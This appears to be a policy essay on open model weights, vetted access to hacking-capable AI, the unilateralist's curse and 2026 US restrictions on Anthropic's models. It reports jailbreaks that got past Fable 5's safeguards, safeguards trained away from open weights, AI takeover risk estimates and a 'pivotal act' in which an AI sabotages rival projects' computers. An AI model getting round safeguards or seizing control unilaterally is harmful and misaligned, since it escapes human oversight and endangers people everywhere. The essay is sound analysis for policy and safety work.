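A better test would compare similar projects that did and didn't get help. When more projects apply to OSS Scanner than it can scan at once, Anthropic could choose the order at random, then compare how many flaws are exploited in the projects that went first and in those that had to wait. Exploited flaws are rare, so this would take hundreds of projects and perhaps more than a year. It would be quicker to count how often outsiders independently report a flaw that Anthropic has found but not yet revealed. The more often they do, the weaker Rescorla's case for leaving flaws unreported.

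## Releasing model weights to everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their strongest security models, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. A hospital, a student and a ransomware gang can all download the same files, and the developer can't cut any of them off later. Open weights are therefore closer to a pure public good than any other form of release.

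Openly released weights fall a little short of a textbook public good, mainly because large models are hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people use such a model through a company that hosts it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence imposes commercial obligations on some of those companies. A small model that runs on a laptop is much closer to the textbook case.

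Vetted access is a club good whose benefits spill over to outsiders through the repairs that approved users make. But those repairs reach only software that approved users maintain. If a regional water company runs a program that its own staff wrote, no outsider has the code to repair it. With an open model, the company could scan the program without applying for access. However, releasing the weights doesn't protect people who can't use the model and have nobody to use it for them, and it leaves them facing better-equipped attackers.

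### The case for openness

The most direct argument for open weights is that they create more defenders. Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, points out in *The Future is for Everyone*. Extra defenders matter more for private systems, where the person who finds a flaw can often fix it the same day, than for popular open-source projects, whose maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

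Independent safety researchers also benefit. With the weights, they can retrain a model, study it without its safeguards and examine its internal computations. Ordinary access through a developer's service rarely allows any of this. Seger and colleagues acknowledged the value of outside scrutiny but thought developers could allow much of it by giving researchers and auditors special access. That access would depend on developers being willing to grant it to their critics.

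Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can keep using it even if the supplier raises its prices, retires the model or closes their account. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. These examples strongly support publishing small models, but they give less support to publishing the largest ones, which no phone can run.

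Releasing weights can also spread power. If three companies control all the best models, they decide what everyone else may ask, and a government that wants to control the technology needs to pressure only three companies. Publishing the weights weakens that control but doesn't end it, because the publisher still decides whether there will be a next version, and whoever owns the most computers can run the most copies.

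### Zuckerberg's balance of power

The argument about power became prominent in the summer of 2026. Zuckerberg (2026) made it in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal in July, and expanded it in the Meta essay two weeks later. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, he writes, that person could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, systems would be more secure than they are today, because people would use it to harden and update them.

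This works only if the tool helps defenders more than attackers, and Zuckerberg expects that it will. He argues that open-source software has become more secure because many people look for its flaws, and that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He also predicts that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

The last of these may well come true, but it describes only the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, not the dangerous middle. The point about computing power is also odd in this argument, since it makes safety depend on defenders having more of it than everyone else. Zuckerberg even proposes that developers give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can start patching critical systems before the public release, which amounts to a head start for defenders. He wants to keep it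 short because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

Zuckerberg doesn't extend the argument fully to biology. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), the July article said that governments and other institutions should coordinate on responsible deployment where a model poses biological risks. The August essay is less definite. It asks developers to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. It says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases begin to appear.

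David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, thinks the exemption undermines the whole argument. If the strategy can't handle the most dangerous use, he says, it can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. This goes a little too far, because defence is so much harder in biology that it is reasonable to treat the two differently. But the exemption does create a practical problem, because a general-purpose model stores its knowledge of hacking and virology in the same weights. A developer can't give everyone the hacking knowledge and only vetted people the virology unless it finds a way to take the virology out.

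Wroe's other objections are stronger. People spent whole careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for two superpowers, and nobody has shown that 8.3 billion people with powerful AI would settle into a stable balance. Even if they did, great damage could come first. He also rejects the choice between giving the technology to everyone and concentrating it in a few hands, since elected governments can regulate access.

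In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how to deal with a harm that society can't recover from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton also notes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports the goal but calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. Meta has begun to act on the argument. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company was releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer and planned to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

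### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Seger and colleagues wrote about open weights in 2023, just after Meta published Llama 2. They doubted that any existing model was capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, but they expected that to change soon. They advised developers not to publish the weights of some highly capable models, "at least not initially", and to look for safer ways to share the benefits.

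Their main worry was that tests before a release reveal little about what happens after it. Anyone with the weights and some skill can train away the safeguards and train the model to do dangerous things it couldn't do when the developer tested it. If the developer later discovers a serious problem, it can't recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

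Open weights also let attackers skip three steps needed to misuse a closed model: getting an account, getting past the safeguards, and finishing before the developer notices. If each step worked half the time, one attempt in eight to misuse a closed model would succeed.

Much of what Seger and colleagues expected has now happened, at least in hacking. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, and NIST reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The model was worse at this than the best closed models. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed reports that it also took control of Chrome's JavaScript engine in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in about 20.

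Those figures understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which a criminal can't do. A criminal may therefore get more use from a weaker model that helps than from a stronger one that refuses.

Newer open models are also better at writing exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Criminals don't need the best model. Cheap open models played a large part in the attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre reported in autumn 2026. Resold access to closed models did too, so keeping weights private doesn't completely stop criminals from using a model.

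### An estimate in lives

The most careful estimate of the biological risk is in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt wrote it just after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of a model that could do this would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping such models behind good safeguards.

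Most of that number comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a point, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt thinks the worst cases account for much of the risk, partly because one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

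Greenblatt acknowledges that his estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to start a pandemic. One commenter pointed out that terrorists have always had cheap ways to do great damage and have rarely used them. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to give probabilities this low. The lack of an attack so far is very weak evidence about a risk this small.

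At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, brings economic benefits that large. He still thinks open release at this level is probably justified, because he is far more worried about AI systems taking control from people. He puts the chance of that at about 30%, and the expected deaths from this and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models could reduce that risk by helping outside researchers study it and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

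The argument depends heavily on those figures. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open release would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it lowered the larger toll by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, the reduction would have to be one part in 80, which is a lot to expect from some extra research.

The research benefit is also in doubt. Another commenter looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found hardly any, because researchers mostly work with much smaller ones. If that is typical, developers could keep most of the benefit by publishing only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt expected researchers to use larger models over time but thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would basically not matter. He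 also thought the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company that wants to keep its weights private can therefore weaken the case for releasing them by providing that access.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for open release, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He expects its harms to outweigh its benefits once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by around 50%, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is less sure about models that speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks releasing those models would probably be harmful too. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the best closed models are now much closer to being able to survive on their own.

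### Leaving out the dangerous parts

If a developer could remove the dangerous abilities and publish the rest, most of this argument would go away. Moonshot tried something like that in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above Kimi K3's 33%.

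Without the cut, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points higher than Kimi K3. The cut reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot made the release less dangerous, but an attacker who switched to the new model still got a far better tool.

The effect was probably small because writing an exploit is mostly programming. It involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what it really does and testing one idea after another. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A model that learns to repair difficult programs this way will probably also get better at breaking them, even if nobody shows it an attack. Removing more of the skill might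 make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

Biology may be a better candidate for this approach, since a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology. Greenblatt guesses that leaving dangerous virology data out of training, or making the model unlearn it, could cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three. By his estimate, that would save at least 50,000 lives a year. The remaining risk comes mainly from people who restore the knowledge by training the model on the missing data. The open model would be less useful to vaccine researchers, but they could apply for vetted access to a model that kept the knowledge.

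Developers are also looking for safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* describes training that makes safeguards harder to remove, and encryption that would let only people with a key modify the model. Both are at an early stage. They need to withstand an attacker who has the whole model, unlimited time and no one watching, which is much harder than stopping someone who can only type requests into a website.

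### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open, but access to those above certain risk thresholds would be more limited.

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk on credible tests | The weights, for anyone | No |
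| Above a risk threshold but valuable to science | The weights, for credentialed researchers | Only by asking for them back |
| Suitable for supervised study | Use in a closed environment, without the weights | Yes |
| Too dangerous for any of these | Nothing | There is nothing to end |

The second tier is modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which let approved researchers work with sensitive records under strict rules. The comparison is imperfect because a leak of medical records seriously harms the people in them, whereas a leaked model would permanently give everyone a dangerous capability. The closed environment seems better for most research, provided that researchers can retrain the model and examine its internals.

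The proposal gives much of the work of setting thresholds to government AI safety institutes, helped by specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which has a scientific board to assess new developments in chemistry. Experts won't always agree. Two American reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies and the RAND Corporation, found that AI still couldn't produce such a weapon without considerable human expertise. But RAND was much more alarmed, partly because it looked at general-purpose models, while the National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools.

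The biggest difficulty is that a tier protects nobody if another company ignores it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it might help someone make weapons. The same month, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which went on to beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this.

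Access could also be tiered by time. A developer could keep a model closed while defenders use it, then publish the weights once the urgent repairs are done or an equally capable open model exists. The marginal risk would be much lower by then, and everyone who wants to be independent of the supplier would eventually get the model. Seger and colleagues likewise thought that a model too risky to publish at first might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient.

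### How far behind open models are

The time available for this is short. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and that of the first public closed model with an equal score on a general index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. There is no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

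Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more realistic, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. None of these measures counts models that laboratories have built but not released.

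Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that at the end of 2025, no public model could solve any of the long attack scenarios in one of its hacking tests. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed later that year. Closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tasks, mainly because they recovered better from setbacks. GLM 5.3 built exploits for Firefox less than seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at this kind of work. The restriction probably gave defenders something like half a year, close to the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated for a very simplified race.

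### When others publish anyway

Withholding a model limits what people can download only if the model is more capable than any that other developers are willing to publish. If Anthropic had published its best model on 3 December, everyone would have had abilities that open models might otherwise have reached about three months later, or more if the private benchmarks are accurate. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model that day would have been up to 84 days further behind, which is the gap between Kimi and Ergo. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, the most capable model available to attackers would have been the same, as measured by Raschka's index. Amazon could therefore offer an American alternative to Chinese models at little extra risk, unless Ergo is better than Kimi at something dangerous that the index doesn't measure.

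A leader's restraint may also slow down followers that train their models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so anyone who copies Claude's answers gets few examples of that skill. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so well on ordinary tests and so badly on exploits. This is plausible, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% suggests that the obstacle doesn't last. A company that can afford enough reinforcement learning can teach its model the skill without copying anyone.

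Laws could make more developers withhold their weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have stopped Amazon and Meta but not Moonshot, which publishes the strongest open model. It would have made American users somewhat more dependent on Chinese suppliers without making them much safer, at least until Chinese developers agreed to similar limits.

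A leading developer still gains several months by keeping its weights private, and that time is valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. A company that is behind may do more good by removing the most dangerous knowledge from its model than by refusing to publish, because it can set an example without leaving its users worse off than a competitor's. But neither approach can stop a more optimistic developer from publishing an equally good model, so open weights are especially exposed to the unilateralist's curse.

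## Whether one developer should decide alone

Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of the same dangerous model. All five want only what is best for the world, and they study the risks separately. If four decide against publishing and one decides in favour, everyone gets the model. The most optimistic developer has decided for the rest, and its optimism may be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013; revised 2016) named this problem and proposed ways to deal with it.

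One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have brought them in, but there were still almost none in 1859, when a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the curse works

In the model, a release has a true value that nobody knows. Each developer's estimate of it contains a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and each developer releases if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative and each developer has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of *N* developers releases is

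1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the release is worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. All five hold back about 42% of the time, so the chance that at least one releases is about 58%. With ten developers it is 82%. None of them is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is probably about right, but the capability is released if even the highest estimate alone is above zero. Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

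The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. Suppose a plan to give defenders early access to every new model is worth +1 but works only if all five developers join. If each wrongly refuses 16% of the time, the plan fails 58% of the time.

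### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block something alone, until neither happens too often.

One alternative to deciding alone is for developers to share evidence and reasoning before any of them decides. This is often the best remedy, but developers may not know about one another, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Sharing can also cause the harm they want to avoid. For example, a laboratory can't ask its rivals whether a way of breaking encryption is safe to reveal without revealing at least some of it to them.

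A developer can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should ask how good the release would look if everybody else had examined it and thought it harmful. It should therefore require more than a barely positive estimate. If the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best minimum estimate is 0.54 with two developers and 1 with four. When four developers all use a minimum of 1, the chance that somebody makes a release worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody makes a release worth +1 is still 94%.

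A developer that is cautious alone achieves much less. If only one of the five developers raises its minimum to 1, the chance of the harmful release falls from 58% to 51%. If four raise it, the chance is still 23%.

The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to the group or to somebody with authority over it. In the example, a majority of the five would vote for the harmful release only 3% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for everyone would cut the chance to 16%, the error rate of a single developer. Bostrom and colleagues prefer to rely on existing laws and customs, on a vote, or, where a vote is impossible, on each actor's honest guess about how it would go. A developer can still think the group is wrong, as long as it complies with the decision.

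### Would the principle have made history better?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity might not have helped in the past. It seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, because most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds more people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so another reason to conform would mostly slow progress. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

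That last claim is doubtful. In the late 1970s the staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works, which probably only four governments knew. They thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and shielding policy from public scrutiny, so they published what they had found, even though they understood that it might help other countries build the bomb.

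Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Similarly, markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. The curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies, where nobody is ready to catch a mistake. Armstrong's example of bad regulation is leaded petrol, which the governments of the 1920s were not equipped to control. He thought future AI would combine all three problems.

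Differences in how easily a mistake can be corrected explain much of the disagreement about whether one developer should decide alone. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, other astronomers could have corrected him with little harm done, but nobody can take back a dangerous model's weights once they are released. Vetted access falls in between, because the developer can end it but approved users keep what they have learned.

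It also matters who bears the harm. Tubman risked her own life for enslaved people who had no say in the laws that held them. A developer that releases a hacking tool keeps the revenue, while hospitals and water companies bear much of the risk. Deferring to the other developers doesn't solve this, because they don't bear that risk either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote could include everyone affected. Such a vote might also have supported Ellsberg's leak.

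Whether the developers make the same mistakes also matters, though the effect is less obvious. They run similar tests on similar models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The table repeats the example of five developers and a release worth −1.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors (correlation 0.5) | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer releases | 58% | 41% | 16% |
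| A majority votes to release | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because five developers who think alike are in effect fewer than five independent judges. But shared errors also make a vote less useful. Shared financial interests are worse. If the prospect of profit leads all five to overrate the release by half a unit, a majority approves it 17% of the time even if their other errors are independent. A group deciding about a release therefore needs members who have different evidence and no financial stake in the outcome.

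### Pivotal acts

In a pivotal act, a developer would use its AI to stop all other projects, for example by sabotaging their computers. Others could not opt out, whereas they can ignore a patch or a published safety method. The usual example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips on which models run, though supporters use it to show how much power such an act would need, not as a plan. A successful pivotal act would protect people everywhere without their help, so it resembles a unilateral public good, but it would also harm everyone whose work or property it destroyed. It could be catastrophic if the AI were less safe than its makers believed.

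The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, objects that the arguments for pivotal acts are flawed and that merely intending to carry one out does harm. A company that prepares to shut down its rivals will frighten them and governments long before it can do so, making them less willing to cooperate on safety. Critch would prefer many people and institutions to change the world's direction through separate acts. A developer could help by demonstrating alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then press for regulation.

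The strongest reply is that governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, although everybody understands what a plague is and no giant industry depends on such experiments. A ban on dangerous AI would be much harder to achieve. Supporters of pivotal acts concede that aiming for one causes problems, but they think it is far more likely to prevent a catastrophe than waiting for governments to agree. In their view, Critch lists the problems with pursuing a pivotal act without comparing its chances of success with those of government agreement.

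A lone developer would still face problems after a successful pivotal act. Governments would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories, so it would have to defend itself and keep stopping them. In effect, it would have to govern the world. An AI that could do this safely might be as hard to build as one that made the pivotal act unnecessary.

Events in 2026 partly support Critch. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April, and by early June the US government, which had previously favoured very light regulation, had ordered officials to set up a voluntary testing scheme. But a voluntary scheme in one country is far from a worldwide ban, so the reply still mostly holds.

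Some supporters make a more modest proposal. Well-meaning developers shouldn't seek this kind of power, but a developer that happens to have it should use it after weighing the risk that its own AI is unsafe. One supporter asks why such teams would get that calculation systematically wrong. The unilateralist's curse is a good answer. Even if the teams' estimates are right on average, the team that acts is likely to be one that overestimated its AI's safety. This is about the worst decision for one developer to make alone, because a mistake would be irreversible and would harm people everywhere.

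### The US restrictions on Fable and Mythos

In 2026 the US government began to take part in decisions about releases. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create compulsory licences.

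On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic would have faced penalties if it hadn't complied (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

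The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

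On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company had to promise to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

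If Anthropic's account is right, this was the unilateralist's curse in reverse. One government could block a release that was probably good for most people, and it cut off defenders in allied countries along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

It is not clear how voluntary the new arrangements are. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited one unnamed source who said future partners in Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".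 In practice a request may have much the same effect as a requirement, because a developer that has just seen the government shut off a rival's model will think carefully before refusing.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework that the administration did not plan to publish. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments.

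### Who counts as a defender

Developers who run vetted access have several conflicts of interest. They build the capability that makes new protection necessary, sell some of that protection, and decide who can have the strongest version of it. Fear of a model also helps them sell security products. They may favour big customers when choosing partners, and they may end a restriction because they are losing too many sales rather than because defenders are ready.

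Anthropic may still have chosen its partners well. A company such as Microsoft is a large customer, but it also maintains software that much of the world depends on, so repairing its products protects many people. An honest developer and a self-interested one might therefore choose much the same partners, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one had chosen them.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases and export controls could leave control of AI with a few companies and US agencies. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it released Fable 5 and silently passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 if they looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into another model. AI researchers objected, and two days after the release the company apologised and made the switch visible. Users could protest because they found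 out, but they might never learn of other such decisions.

The Stimson Center also fears that the government could use safety measures to discipline companies it dislikes. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. The think tank would rather put money and attention into patching and stronger infrastructure, and notes that the administration has proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, its cybersecurity agency, by $700 million. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, since no earlier model was like it.

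The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the market to decide who gets the best tools. It objects to officials choosing which firms win and lose, and doesn't think companies choose any better. Large firms get early access, while small ones wait or never qualify. If developers need official approval, they will also move money from research to lawyers and lobbyists.

Its complaint about small defenders is fair, but its solution doesn't account for people outside the transaction. A customer who buys a hacking tool doesn't pay for the harm that other buyers do with it, so the price excludes that harm. The institute replies that attackers have equivalent tools anyway. It cites tests in which eight cheap open models all detected a flaw that Mythos Preview had made famous. However, the testers gave those models the relevant code. Finding the flaw in a whole operating system is much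 harder, and turning it into an attack takes another skill. The open models did lag behind Mythos Preview in April, though the gap has since narrowed.

OpenAI answers such complaints by replacing hand-picking with rules. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity and monitoring how they used its models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's approach is fairer to competent people without connections, but an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. OpenAI also still wrote the rules and initially kept its most permissive model for a limited group of vetted users.

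Anthropic accepts that it shouldn't have the final say on releases. It says the government should be able to block unsafe ones through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. It also wants the same rules to apply to every leading developer. This would address the worry about a company judging its own product, but Congress would have to pass the law.

### Alternatives to a lone decision

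A second decision-maker prevents some harmful releases but blocks some good ones. Suppose a release goes ahead only if the developer and an independent reviewer both approve it, and each misjudges it 16% of the time. A harmful release then goes ahead about 3% of the time instead of 16%, but a beneficial one is blocked 29% of the time instead of 16%. This is probably a good trade for the weights of a very capable model, because nobody can recall them once they are released. It is a bad trade for a private report to a maintainer about a flaw, because a mistaken report does little harm and every day of delay leaves users exposed. Developers should be free to send such reports without asking anyone.

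With five developers, the number of reviewers also matters. If each developer has its own reviewer, at least one release worth −1 goes ahead about 12% of the time, and at least one developer almost always makes the good release. If all five share one reviewer, the harmful release goes ahead 9% of the time, but the reviewer mistakenly blocks the good release for all five 16% of the time.

Telling a government first makes most sense when the government needs to act, such as by warning power grid operators. Anthropic and OpenAI told a government first about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. Officials may also know things about attackers that a company doesn't. But a national government answers to its own citizens, and the benefits and harms of a release are global. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among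 countries, because the most permissive country decides.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials evaluate models under published legal provisions. There is one good reason for secrecy, which is that developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen. But a government could keep the test questions secret and still publish what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, who can use it and how long the restriction lasts.

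Published criteria would also have helped in June. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. The government could still have disputed that account, but both sides would have been judging the technique by the same criteria.

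Outside reviewers can check a developer's claims without sharing its commercial interest. Before Fable 5's release, the American and British governments and several private organisations worked with Anthropic's teams to test its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The Amazon researchers still found something new, which is a good reason to have many reviewers who work in different ways. Reviewers also need enough access, and RUSI notes that nobody has agreed on how much is enough. If the developer can choose its reviewers and withdraw their access, they have a reason to soften their criticism.

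Joint decisions among developers come closest to the vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Developers understand the models and could act faster than a legislature. But companies that agree on when to release products can also agree to protect their profits, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that the principle of conformity could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. Giving seats to hospitals, software maintainers and independent scientists would make the members' errors and interests more varied, but the group's decisions still wouldn't bind a developer that stays outside.

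For a model like Mythos Preview, the best arrangement would probably combine several of these. The developer would immediately give access to a small group of defenders, under published criteria and with a way to appeal. Independent reviewers would examine any plan for wider release, and a public authority could block that release for stated reasons. The authority should have a deadline, perhaps the 30 days in the executive order, after which the developer could go ahead. Otherwise officials could block a good release by not answering.
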